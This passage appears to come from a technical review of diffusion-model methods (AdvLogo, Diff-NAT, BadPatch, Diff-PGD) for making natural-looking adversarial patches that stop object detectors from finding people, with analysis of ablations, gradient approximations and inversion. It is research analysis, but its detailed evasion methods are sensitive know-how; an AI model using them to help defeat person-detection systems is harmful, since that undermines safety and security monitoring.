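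A test against a defence gives some indirect evidence that the finished patches resemble ordinary pictures. The defence, Segment and Complete, looks for adversarial patches in an image and removes them before detection. It raised the average mAP on detectors other than the one used for training by at most 1.20 points for AdvLogo, but by up to 19.37 points for pixel-optimised patches. It rarely removed enough of an AdvLogo patch to improve detection much. This test did not include the direct search either.

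### What the unconditional embedding adds

The second input that AdvLogo changes is the vector for the empty prompt. Rearranging the formula for classifier-free guidance shows why this has an effect:

$$\hat\varepsilon = w\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - (w-1)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

At the common guidance scale of $w = 7.5$, guidance multiplies the unconditional prediction by $-6.5$, so the sampler moves away from whatever the unconditional embedding represents. An attacker can therefore redirect the picture by changing that embedding, without editing the prompt. Miao and colleagues do this only at step $T$, to save computation, and use the ordinary empty prompt in the other 19 steps. They update the embedding by plain gradient descent, with a very small step size and no bound on how far it can move.

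In an ablation, patches were trained on YOLOv2 and tested on it and six other detectors. As in NAP, the clean score is 100% by construction.

| What the search changes | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.52 | 73.92 |
| Unconditional embedding | 61.40 | 71.70 |
| Starting latent | 39.82 | 55.42 |
| Both | 37.60 | 44.13 |

The first row is a control, a generated dog that the search has not altered. Compared with it, changing only the embedding has little effect, and most of the white-box strength comes from changing the latent. Adding the embedding to the latent search lowers mAP on YOLOv2 by 2.22 points but lowers the average on the other detectors by 11.29. The largest drop is on YOLOv4-tiny, from 48.54 to 33.30. If the separate reductions in mAP added up, searching both would bring the average to 53.20.

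Miao and colleagues think the unconditional embedding determines which part of the category the denoising ends up in. This could explain the transfer result, since a search over the latent alone may settle on details that only YOLOv2 handles badly, while the combined search may reach a different sort of dog that confuses several detectors. However, the ablation reports only one result for each setting. A different random starting latent might change the scores by several points, so it is hard to know how much of the 11-point gain would remain over repeated runs.

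### Does every category contain an adversarial subspace?

To test their hypothesis beyond one prompt, Miao and colleagues repeated the attack on YOLOv2 with a second subject and a second style word:

| Prompt | mAP on YOLOv2 | Average mAP on six other detectors |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog, 8k" | 37.60 | 44.13 |
| "a dog, portrait" | 34.54 | 48.99 |
| "a tree, 8k" | 31.21 | 54.00 |
| "a tree, portrait" | 40.50 | 52.49 |

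They conclude that dogs attack better than trees, and that some categories may be inherently more adversarial. Dog patches do transfer better, but the strongest patch against YOLOv2 itself is a tree. The style word also matters. Replacing "8k" with "portrait" makes the dog patch almost 5 points worse in transfer and the tree patch slightly better.

All four patches weaken all the detectors, which fits the hypothesis, but two nouns are little evidence for a claim about every category. The table also doesn't include an unoptimised tree patch, so part of the tree patch's effect may come from covering the person. A patch's effect also depends on the detector. When Miao and colleagues trained a dog patch on each of the seven detectors in turn, white-box mAP ranged from 18.66 on YOLOv5 to 48.02 on SSD, another single-pass detector. The "dog" category seems to contain pictures that almost disable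 YOLOv5, but the search found nothing comparable for SSD.

The other half of the hypothesis is that people still see a dog. Miao and colleagues used a pretrained model to score how attractive the patches look, but this score doesn't measure whether they still show the subject. Keeping the prompt fixed doesn't guarantee that they will. Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch*, searched the starting latent with the fixed prompt "a picture full of leaf-like green color", and without further constraints the patch gradually stopped matching the prompt.

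Their explanation involves cross-attention, the operation by which the prompt enters the denoising network. At each location in the latent, the network computes a weight for each word, and these weights form an attention map. The search keeps the word vectors fixed, but the weights also depend on the latent. If the latent moves far from where it began, the maps change, and the prompt no longer shapes the picture in the same way.

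Li and colleagues therefore add a loss that compares the attention map $A_{i,j}$, at denoising step $i$ and network layer $j$, with the map from before the search:

$$L_{prompt} = 1 - \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{A_{i,j}\cdot A^{initial}_{i,j}}{\lVert A_{i,j}\rVert\,\lVert A^{initial}_{i,j}\rVert}$$

The loss is 0 when all the maps are unchanged. Another term penalises differences between the finished latent and the original. When Li and colleagues increased the weight of both terms, the patches looked more natural but were less effective. AdvLogo already limits how far the latent can move, so its dogs may drift less than the green pattern did. But if drifting away from the subject makes an attack stronger, a high score alone is weak evidence of an adversarial region *inside* the category.

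### Diff-NAT lets the subject word change

Yan and colleagues made this drift part of their method, Diff-NAT (2026), because they think the pictures that best fool a detector may lie far from the region covered by "dog".

The starting prompt is "A high quality image of a dog". Stable Diffusion splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. The text encoder then turns these vectors into the text embedding. Diff-NAT makes the vector for "dog" trainable and keeps the others fixed. The detector's gradient passes back through the denoising network and the text encoder to this vector, and an optimiser updates it.

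Earlier work on image classifiers used almost the same procedure. *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) started from prompts such as "A high-quality image of a cat" and changed the vector for the class word until the classifier ResNet-50 misidentified the picture. This worked in 43.5% of 200 attempts, compared with 20% for changing the text embedding and 10% for changing the latent. Changing the word vector may work better than changing the text embedding because the changed vector still passes through the encoder with the rest of the phrase, so the output may stay closer to something a real phrase could produce. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) later combined this kind of word search with momentum, again against a classifier. Diff-NAT's new elements are its use against object detectors and its alternation with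 a search over the latent.

For the latent, Yan and colleagues use a sign step with momentum:

$$g_{i+1} = \mu\,g_i + \frac{\nabla_{z_T} L_{det}}{\lVert \nabla_{z_T} L_{det}\rVert}, \qquad z_T \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(z_T - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1}),\,-\tau,\,\tau\big)$$

The program rescales each new gradient and adds it to a running total $g$, then moves every latent value by $\eta = 0.02$ in the direction of the total's sign. Because the decay factor $\mu$ is 1, earlier gradients keep their full weight in the total. If the rescaled gradient for one latent value is 0.3, then $-0.1$, then $-0.1$ again, the running total is 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. The value moves in the same direction at all three steps, even though the last two gradients point the other way. This prevents a few unusual photographs from reversing the search.

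The clip is meant to keep the latent near a standard Gaussian, but the published setting of $\tau = 0.2$ would not do this if it limited the values themselves. About 84% of the values in a standard Gaussian have a magnitude above 0.2, and clipping them all would reduce the latent's standard deviation from 1 to about 0.19. The denoising network would then receive an input very unlike the noise it was trained on. The 0.2 may instead limit how far each value can move from its start, which would allow ten steps in one direction. In that case, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.2, compared with 0.33 in AdvLogo. This might explain why Diff-NAT's patches keep their quality even though the method changes latent values directly, which AdvLogo avoids.

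Yan and colleagues alternate between the two searches, updating the word for 15 epochs (passes through the training images) at a time and the latent for 200. They run 630 epochs in total and update the word in less than a tenth of them, whichever search comes first. Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes the 256-by-256-pixel patches in 50 denoising steps.

### Does a fixed category limit the attack?

In their ablation, Yan and colleagues trained and tested patches on YOLOv3, starting from the "dog" prompt. They tried the word search, the latent search and both together at 256 pixels, but report results only for the latent search at 512 pixels.

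| What the search changes | AP at 256 × 256 pixels | AP at 512 × 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Subject word only | 32.97 | not reported |
| Starting latent only | 56.53 | 24.24 |
| Both | 22.87 | not reported |

The first column of the table supports their claim. Searching only the latent gives an AP of 56.53, and searching the word as well lowers it by almost 34 points. Changing only the word also works much better than changing only the latent, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues found the same order with a classifier. This doesn't conflict with AdvLogo's ablation, in which the embedding did little by itself, because AdvLogo changes the vector for the empty prompt at one denoising step, while Diff-NAT's word influences all 50.

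The second column is harder to reconcile with the claim. A latent search with the fixed word "dog" reached 24.24 at 512 pixels, only 1.37 points behind the full method at 256. Most of the gap that Yan and colleagues attribute to the fixed category therefore disappears when the resolution doubles. They attribute the improvement to Stable Diffusion working better at 512 pixels and allowing finer control over details. The search can also adjust 16,384 latent values instead of 4,096. At 256 pixels, the word search may be making up for having too few latent values to adjust and for a generator that works less well at that resolution.

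The ablation shows that learning the word makes a smaller picture, which takes less compute to generate, about as effective as a larger one with a fixed subject. This finding is useful but narrower than the claim about categories. The full method might still gain a lot from learning the word at 512 pixels, but the ablation doesn't include that result.

Yan and colleagues base a second argument on four fixed prompts at 512 pixels, with only the latent changing. AP was 24.24 for the dog, 25.35 for "A photograph of an astronaut riding a horse", 53.88 for "Cat stretching on sunlit windowsill" and 60.11 for "A sunflower field under a bright blue sky". This 36-point spread shows that a bad choice of prompt can make a patch much less effective, at least with one starting latent. However, the prompts differ in more than category, since the dog prompt asks for a single subject and the sunflower prompt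 describes a landscape. Each prompt also has only one reported result, with no unoptimised version of the picture for comparison, so some of the spread may have been there before the search began.

Even if prompts really differ this much, an attacker can benefit without learning the word, since trying these four prompts and keeping the best would give 24.24. A fixed category is a serious limit only if the attacker is committed to a particular subject, such as sunflowers, or if almost all subjects work badly, whereas two of these four worked well.

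The search procedure can matter as much as the subject. Miao and colleagues also trained a dog patch on YOLOv3 at 512 pixels with a fixed prompt, but mAP fell only to 43.01. That is almost 19 points higher than Yan and colleagues' result for a dog at the same resolution. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different Stable Diffusion versions, losses and optimisers, and possibly different patch sizes on the person. It still suggests that a weak search may explain a weak result with a fixed category.

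### Prompt wording without a search

*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides better-sampled evidence that wording matters, though for a different kind of attack. Its patches are pictures that a detector should mistake for a stop sign, generated by Stable Diffusion without optimising each picture individually. Ji and colleagues wrote 15 prompts, each removing a different combination of a stop sign's usual colour, shape, text and pattern. They generated 50 pictures per prompt and tested each picture from 180 simulated viewing angles. Only a minority of the prompts worked well. Even prompts that removed the same number of features differed greatly in how well they worked, and averaging over 50 pictures makes it much less likely that these differences are due to chance.

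Ji and colleagues also tried describing the property they wanted in the prompt, with phrases such as "detectable at multiple angles in all directions", but this made the patches worse. They conclude that the text encoder cannot interpret such an abstract goal. They then used a detector's gradient to learn the vector for a made-up word. Adding that word to the prompts raised attack success across angles by about 59% in relative terms in digital tests. An optimiser can therefore find useful directions in the space of word vectors that ordinary English phrases do not reach, which supports Diff-NAT's decision to search there. Ji and colleagues add a new word and leave "stop sign" in the prompt, whereas Diff-NAT changes the word for the subject itself.

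### What is left of the prompt?

Once Diff-NAT has changed the vector for "dog", it may no longer correspond to any word, because a vocabulary is a finite list of vectors and the optimiser moves through the space between them. Yan and colleagues show a series of patches that begins with a dog and passes through other subjects as training continues. Nobody could type the final prompt. The term "text-prompted" therefore accurately describes the start of the search and the rest of the prompt, "A high quality image of a", but no longer describes what the picture shows.

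An attack on a classifier fails if the search turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", because that answer is correct. Lin, Zhang and colleagues therefore penalize the distance between the changed vector and the original, although they found that the penalty was often unnecessary when the search took few steps. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) sets stricter limits. It leaves the class word untouched, adds a trainable token after it and confines each component of that token's vector to between $-2.5$ and $2.5$.

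The published update for Diff-NAT's word has no such penalty or bound. A patch can hide a person whatever it depicts, so the method doesn't need to preserve the dog as long as the result looks like an ordinary picture of something. However, the method gives up control over the subject, which was one of the attractions of a text prompt. In their user study, Yan and colleagues asked 45 people to choose the most natural-looking patches, but did not ask them to name what the patches showed.

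## How does the gradient get back through the denoising network?

The detection loss depends on the finished patch, but the attack changes a latent that the network has yet to denoise. AdvLogo's latent still has 20 denoising steps ahead of it, and BadPatch's has 25. To find out how a change in the latent $z_t$ would affect the loss, the program multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in between. Counting only the steps that the sampler takes, so that $z_0$ is the clean latent,

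$$\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t}$$

Every factor after the first contains the derivative of the denoising network at one step. Computing that derivative requires the network's activations (intermediate results) from that step. Ordinary backpropagation keeps every step's activations in memory until the backward pass reaches that step.

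### Taking few denoising steps

Lin and colleagues estimate that ordinary backpropagation through $N$ denoising steps of Stable Diffusion takes $4.1N + 6.2$ gigabytes (GB) of graphics memory at half precision. That is 18.5 GB for three steps and 26.7 GB for five, while the RTX 3090 card in their experiments has 24 GB. By the same formula, AdvLogo's 20 steps would take 88 GB and BadPatch's 25 steps 109 GB, more than the 80 GB of the largest A100, a data-centre card. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports that a different diffusion model, a 2 GB network, needs up to 25 GB after five steps. Almost all of this memory holds activations, since one latent of 16,384 values takes up about 33 kilobytes at half precision.

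The simplest solution is to take few denoising steps. The 2023 version of Diffusion to Confusion takes three, which fit on one RTX 3090. Even so, Lin and colleagues had to reduce the batch from eight photographs to four for YOLOv3 and to one for YOLOv4, because those detectors need more memory.

A short chain may also give a more useful gradient. In *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked image classifiers with gradients computed through the whole chain. Their attack weakened when they used more than ten steps, which they attribute to errors that build up in a deep chain of gradients.

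### Computing the gradient one step at a time

The program can also save memory with gradient checkpointing, which stores little more than the small latents between steps and recomputes the rest. On the backward pass, it runs the network again on one stored latent, computes that step's derivative, and discards the activations before moving to the next step. *DiffAttack* (2023), an attack on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, uses a version of this idea. Its memory use stays almost constant up to 1,000 steps, whereas an earlier attack that stored everything could not reach 30 steps on the same card, and the two had comparable running times.

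The supplement to Diffusion to Confusion uses the adjoint method, which has the same purpose. DDIM has no randomness, so one can treat denoising as a continuous process $dx = f_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt$. The adjoint state $a_t = dL/dx_t$ measures how strongly the loss would respond to a change in the latent at time $t$, and it satisfies an equation of its own:

$$\frac{da_t}{dt} = -a_t\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

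The program computes $a_0$ from the detector, then follows this equation in small steps from the clean latent back to the noisy one. It needs the network's derivative only at the current latent, so memory use does not grow with the number of steps. With 16 photographs in a batch, Lin and colleagues measured memory use of 2.9 GB for the part from latent to patch and 5.0 GB for the part from patch to loss. In one experiment they used five steps, just more than their GPU could handle with ordinary backpropagation.

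The adjoint method saves memory, not time. Lin and colleagues found the backward pass through the diffusion model slow, so they reorganised the training to run it less often. All the photographs in a sweep through the training set show the same patch $P$, so the derivative of the patch with respect to the latent is the same for each of them:

$$\sum_b \frac{\partial L_b}{\partial z_t} = \left(\sum_b \frac{\partial L_b}{\partial P}\right)\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_t}$$

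Here $b$ indexes the batches. The original program evaluated the right-hand factor for every batch of 12 photographs. The revised program first sums the detector's gradients over all 614 training photographs, then backpropagates through the diffusion model once. Throughput rose from 1.01 to 30.94 photographs per second.

The revised program processes photographs about 30 times faster, but a patch is not ready 30 times sooner, because each update now uses all 614 photographs instead of 12. An update took about 12 seconds in the original program (12/1.01) and takes about 20 seconds in the revised one (614/30.94). In the ten minutes that the original needed for one sweep through the photographs, it made 52 updates, while the revised program makes about 30 less noisy ones. If the diffusion model takes a fixed time per update and every photograph adds the same amount, the diffusion model takes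 about 11.7 seconds and each photograph about 0.013 seconds.

### Treating the predicted noise as constant

AdvLogo and BadPatch instead leave out most or all of the network's derivatives. The justification comes from the DDIM update. Inserting the estimate of the clean latent into the update and collecting terms gives

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\;z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t - r_{t-1})\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t), \qquad r_t = \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

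where $r_t$ is the ratio of noise to picture in the mixture. The derivative of one step is therefore

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(r_t - r_{t-1})\,\frac{\partial \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}$$

Only the second term involves the network. If we treat the predicted noise as a constant, that term is zero. Each remaining factor has a numerator that cancels the denominator of the next, and since $\bar\alpha_0 = 1$, the whole chain collapses to a single number:

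$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-2}}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\cdots\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_0}{\bar\alpha_1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The published versions of the one-step derivative contain slips. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2024) omits the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$ from the second term. Miao and colleagues combine a difference of two square roots into one root, which leaves a negative number under it. Neither slip changes the result $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, because the approximation drops the second term.

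In Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the variance of the noise added at each step rises from 0.00085 to 0.012 over 1,000 steps. This makes $\bar\alpha_t$ about 0.278 at step 500, where BadPatch starts, and 0.0047 at step 1,000, which is full noise. The factor is therefore about 1.9 at step 500 and 14.6 at step 1,000.

But the size of this factor hardly matters. A sign step uses only the sign of each gradient component, which a positive factor can't change. Adam, the optimiser in BadPatch, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant factor cancels almost completely. BadPatch in effect computes the detector's gradient at the clean latent and applies it to the noisy one. If raising a value in the clean latent would lower the loss, BadPatch raises the value at the same position in the noisy latent.

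The network still affects the picture, because the program denoises the changed latent again after each update, with new noise predictions. The detector therefore always receives a patch made by the full sampler, and the approximation affects only the direction of the next update.

### Why AdvLogo keeps one network derivative

The unconditional embedding influences the patch only through the predicted noise. If AdvLogo treated every prediction as constant, the embedding's gradient would be exactly zero and the optimiser would never change it. Miao and colleagues therefore keep the network's derivative at step $T$, the only step at which they change the embedding, and treat the other 19 predictions as constant. With the slip corrected, the derivative for the embedding $\varnothing_T$ is

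$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \varnothing_T} \approx -(r_T - r_{T-1})\,\frac{\partial \hat\varepsilon}{\partial \varnothing_T}$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the guided noise prediction at that step. The misprint affects a term that AdvLogo uses here, and the minus sign determines which way the embedding moves. But the sampling rule in the paper is correct, and a program that differentiates it automatically would get the right coefficient.

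The program already has this network derivative, so it also uses it in the gradient for the starting latent. AdvLogo's latent search therefore partly reflects how the network responds, unlike BadPatch's. This requires storing the activations of one step, which by Lin and colleagues' formula would bring total memory use to about 10 GB instead of 88 GB.

### What the approximation loses

Applying the DDIM update repeatedly, without any approximation, gives

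$$z_0 = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sum_{i=1}^{t}(r_i - r_{i-1})\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_i,i)$$

The approximation differentiates the first term with respect to $z_t$ but treats the sum as constant. The factor on the first term is 1.9 at the halfway step and 14.6 at full noise. The weights in the sum add up to $r_t$, which is 1.6 and 14.6 at those steps, so the ignored part has about as much weight as the part that remains. AdvLogo keeps the derivative of one prediction in the sum. With 20 equally spaced steps from full noise, that prediction has a weight of 3.7, a quarter of the total.

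Without the ignored part, the gradient no longer reflects which changes the network will remove. Suppose a latent has only two values, which are nearly always equal in natural pictures. A trained network would preserve a change that moves both values together, but might shrink a change that moves them apart to a tenth of its size. Let the detector's gradient at the clean latent be $(3, -4)$, which is the sum of a common part $(-0.5, -0.5)$ and an opposing part $(3.5, -3.5)$. The exact gradient at the noisy latent shrinks the opposing part to $(0.35, -0.35)$, for a total of $(-0.15, -0.85)$. The approximate gradient is a multiple of $(3, -4)$, so its first value has the wrong sign.

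A sign step with the exact gradient raises both values. With the approximate gradient, it lowers the first and raises the second, and the network then undoes nine tenths of that change. The exact step lowers the loss by 1.0 times the step size and the approximate step by 0.7 times, so the approximation can work even though it wastes part of each update. Using more training photographs doesn't correct the error, because every photograph contains the same patch and the gradient goes back through the same denoising steps each time.

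The approximation would also have hidden the vanishing gradient that Lin and colleagues found when $t_{start}$ was close to $T$. The factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ from adding the noise would have cancelled the factor $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ from removing it, so the program would have computed the gradient of an ordinary patch attack at every noise level, even where changing the patch has almost no effect.

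### Has anyone measured the loss?

Neither Miao and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compare their approximation with the full gradient in their patch experiments. The closest evidence comes from attacks that alter whole photographs to fool image classifiers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong.

Jiang and colleagues ran their attack with the constant-noise approximation, which they call skip gradient, and with the full gradient, using checkpointing. When they trained on the classifier ResNet-50, the white-box ASR was 99.6% with the approximation and 99.7% with the full gradient. On nine other classifiers, the average ASR was 75.32% with the approximation and 88.02% with the full gradient. The full gradient also transferred better, by 8.6 to 14.9 points, when they trained on each of three other classifiers.

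The comparison does not isolate the effect of the approximation, because the approximate version used 50 denoising steps and the exact one used only ten. The white-box scores are also so close to 100% that they could hide a difference between the two. A difference could show more clearly with patches, because YOLOv2 still had an mAP of 37.60 against the AdvLogo patch made for it.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) report a larger difference in *SCA*, another attack on classifiers. They call the factor $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ "overly simplistic" and replace it with random probing. They shift the noisy latent slightly in random directions, denoise each version, and estimate the derivative from the changes in the output. This needs only forward passes, so there are no activations to store, but each probe requires a complete run of the sampler. On the classifier used for training, the ASR was 59.6%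 with the constant-noise approximation and 89.0% with probing. On four other classifiers, it averaged 23.5% with the approximation and 56.7% with probing.

These results may overstate the problem for AdvLogo and BadPatch. Pan and colleagues use a sampler other than DDIM and only 10 to 20 steps, and they argue that both choices make the approximation less accurate. Their random probes don't give an exact gradient either, so the experiment shows that a better estimate exists but doesn't measure how far the approximation is from the true derivative.

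A direct test on patches looks feasible. Checkpointing or the adjoint method would solve the memory problem, and the program would need to backpropagate through the diffusion model only once per update, however many photographs it uses. In one round of optimisation, BadPatch trains on 614 photographs in batches of 32 for 200 epochs, which makes about 4,000 updates. At 11.7 seconds per update, the figure implied by Lin and colleagues' timings, the diffusion model's share of the computation would take about 13 hours, though the actual time would depend on the graphics card and the number of denoising steps.

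## How is a real picture or a given scene turned into a patch?

A prompt lets an attacker choose the subject of a patch but not the exact picture. BadPatch starts from a picture the attacker supplies, such as a cartoon or photograph, and edits it until it fools the detector. Other methods match the patch to the place where someone will wear it, by describing the scene in a prompt or copying its colours.

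### Finding the latent behind a picture

To edit a picture with Stable Diffusion, the attacker needs a noisy latent that the model will denoise into that picture. Simply adding random noise doesn't work well at high noise levels, because the noise hides details and the model then invents new ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPatch*, the first version of the BadPatch paper, instead calculate the latent by running DDIM backwards. With $r_t$ again standing for the ratio of noise to picture, one backward step is

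$$\frac{z_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}} = \frac{z_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} + (r_{t+1}-r_t)\,\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

(The published formula again lacks a square-root factor.) An exact reversal would need the network's prediction at $z_{t+1}$, the latent being computed. Inversion instead uses the prediction at $z_t$, assuming that neighbouring latents are similar enough for the two predictions to agree. This approximation adds a small error at each step.

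Classifier-free guidance causes a larger mismatch between inversion and sampling. Wang and colleagues run the inversion with a guidance scale of $w = 1$, but generate pictures with the usual 7.5. Suppose that for one latent value the network predicts noise of 0.50 with the prompt and 0.46 without it. The inversion uses 0.50, but guided sampling uses $0.46 + 7.5 \times 0.04 = 0.76$. After several such steps, the sampler can produce a visibly different picture.

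### Correcting the unconditional embedding

BadPatch repairs this with null-text inversion, a technique for editing photographs. The program keeps the latents $z^*_t$ that it passed through during the inversion, then samples forwards again from the noisiest one. At each step it adjusts the unconditional embedding $\varnothing_t$ to minimise

$$\lVert z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, \varnothing_t, c)\rVert_2^2$$

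where $\bar z_t$ is the current latent and the second term is the latent that the guided step produces from it. The next step continues from the latent that the sampler actually reached, so later embeddings can correct errors that earlier ones left behind. This gives a separate embedding for every step, and together they reproduce the original picture almost perfectly.

In the example above, guided sampling would use 0.50 only if the prediction without the prompt also became 0.50. The correction therefore cancels most of the guidance as long as the latent stays on its original path. During the attack the latent leaves that path, so the two predictions can differ again, and guidance may help pull the picture back towards its prompt. A simpler version of BadPatch could sample with $w = 1$, which removes the unconditional embedding from the formula. The ablations don't include this version,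 so it is unclear how much the correction adds.

Unlike AdvLogo, BadPatch uses the unconditional embeddings only to reproduce the picture and keeps them fixed during the attack.

### A bounded change at the halfway step

The attack adds a change $\delta$ to the latent at the halfway step, $\bar z_{T/2}$. In each update, the program denoises $\bar z_{T/2} + \delta$ in 25 DDIM steps, pastes the resulting patch onto the training photographs and computes the loss. It then adjusts $\delta$, using the gradient that treats the predicted noise as constant, and clips every component of $\delta$ to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

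Wang and colleagues start halfway through denoising because patches often lost their meaning when the attack began at full noise. Over 50 steps, a subtle change to the first latent can grow into a different picture. When they compared starting points, 25 steps gave a high success rate and patches that matched their descriptions more closely. In Diffusion to Confusion, Lin and colleagues also settled on starting about halfway.

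To choose $\epsilon$, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each reference picture, then used CLIP to compare the description with the finished patch. They measured this similarity and the ASR for several values of $\epsilon$ and chose $\epsilon = 0.5$ as a compromise between the two.

That bound is loose. At the halfway step, the noising formula multiplies the clean latent by about 0.53, so a change of 0.5 in the noisy latent corresponds to a change of up to $0.5/0.53 \approx 0.95$ in the clean one if the network doesn't alter it, which is about as large as a typical latent value. Much of the patch's natural look must therefore come from the denoising network, which removes or reshapes changes that don't fit the picture.

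### Keeping the shape and the background

Stable Diffusion generates square images, but an attacker may want a patch in the shape of the cartoon character. BadPatch uses a mask $m$, with ones on the subject and zeros elsewhere, at three stages. Before the inversion, it replaces the background with a single colour. During the attack, it shrinks the mask by a factor of 8 to the size of the latent and sets $\delta$ to zero outside the subject. At the end, it cuts the subject out of the finished picture.

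Protecting the background during the attack helps preserve the subject, even though the final cut already hides the background from the detector. The denoising network and the decoder combine information from different parts of the picture, so a changed background can alter the subject. The Adam optimiser makes this more likely, because its rescaling can turn even a tiny gradient in the background into steps as large as those on the subject. When Wang and colleagues removed the mask, details of the subject became distorted, though they show this only with example pictures and don't report a score for it.

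Wang and colleagues also tested whether an irregular shape weakens a patch, by comparing random noise cut into a square with random noise cut into an irregular shape. The square had the higher ASR on 10 of 11 detectors, with an average of 17.7% against 15.4%. On YOLOv4-tiny, the figures were 26.9% and 20.7%. From this they conclude that effective irregular patches are harder to design. But random noise works mainly by covering part of the person, and an irregular shape covers less than a square of the same height and width. An optimised patch depends much more on its content, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much an irregular shape would weaken it.

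### A loss that counts everyone wearing the patch

NAP's detection loss counts only the highest-scoring box in each image, which Wang and colleagues found slow and unstable. The loss can also fail completely when labels are incomplete. The program pastes patches only on labelled people, so an unlabelled person has no patch and may well have the highest score, which changing the patch can do little to lower.

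BadPatch replaces the maximum with an average over the boxes that belong to labelled people:

$$L_{IoU} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{k}\mathbb{1}\!\left[\max_j \mathrm{IoU}(J_j, J'_k) > t\right]P(J'_k)$$

Here $J'_k$ is a box from the detector, $J_j$ is a labelled box, and $P$ is the product of objectness and class probability. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the detector's box overlaps some labelled box by more than the threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. $M_i$ is the number of boxes in image $i$ that pass this test.

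Suppose two people with patches have confidences of 0.7 and 0.5, and an unlabelled person without a patch has 0.9. The old loss is 0.9, and its gradient with respect to the patch is close to zero. The new loss is $(0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6$, and both patched people contribute to the gradient. In training, the new loss was steadier and the patch reached a high success rate sooner.

Missing labels should cause problems less often when the labels come from the detector's own output, as in NAP's protocol, because every person the detector finds then gets a patch. The averaging would still help. Unlike in He and colleagues' predictor of attack success, the overlap only determines which boxes count, so the gradient acts only on their confidence.

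### What a second pass gains and loses

The finished patch can serve as the reference picture for another round of inversion and attack. Wang and colleagues compared patches after one round and after two. The table again shows the similarity between the patch and GPT-4o's description of the original reference picture.

| Detector | ASR, one pass | ASR, two passes | AP, one pass | AP, two passes | Similarity, one pass | Similarity, two passes |
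|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 82.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% | 3.9% | 77.1 | 72.1 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 75.5% | 79.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 77.6 | 69.4 |
| YOLOv5s | 65.6% | 69.9% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 73.2 | 60.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3% | 38.5% | 26.0% | 22.6% | 72.9 | 60.8 |

On YOLOv4-tiny, the second pass raises ASR by 3.6 points and lowers similarity by 8.2. On Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, it raises ASR by only 1.2 points and lowers similarity by 12.1. However, AP on Faster R-CNN falls by 3.4 points, the largest drop of the four, so the second pass must have lowered many confidences without taking them below the 0.5 threshold used to calculate ASR.

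A second pass can move the picture further from the original because the bound applies to each pass separately. The program inverts the altered picture, lets every value of the new latent move by up to another 0.5, and fits new unconditional embeddings. These embeddings reproduce the altered picture, so they don't restore details lost in the first pass. Repeated passes could in principle move the picture arbitrarily far from the original.

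The similarity score probably understates the change. A description such as "a cartoon cat" fits many different cats, so a patch can lose its likeness to a particular drawing and still match the words. The scale also has no natural unit, so we can't tell from a fall of 8 points whether people would notice. Wang and colleagues use two passes for their main results, so the 79.1% on YOLOv4-tiny, 0.2 points above NAP, is for the patch with the lower similarity.

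### Diff-PGD cleans the picture before each attack step

An attacker who adds less noise can edit a real picture without inverting it. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (Xue, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to attack image classifiers. Its method, Diff-PGD, builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves every pixel a small fixed distance in the direction that increases the classifier's error, then clips the total change to a bound.

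Diff-PGD computes the error on a cleaned copy of the picture. In round $k$, the program adds a little noise to the current picture $x_k$ and denoises it to get the copy $C(x_k)$. It then updates the picture:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x_k}\, l(f(C(x_k)), y)\big)$$

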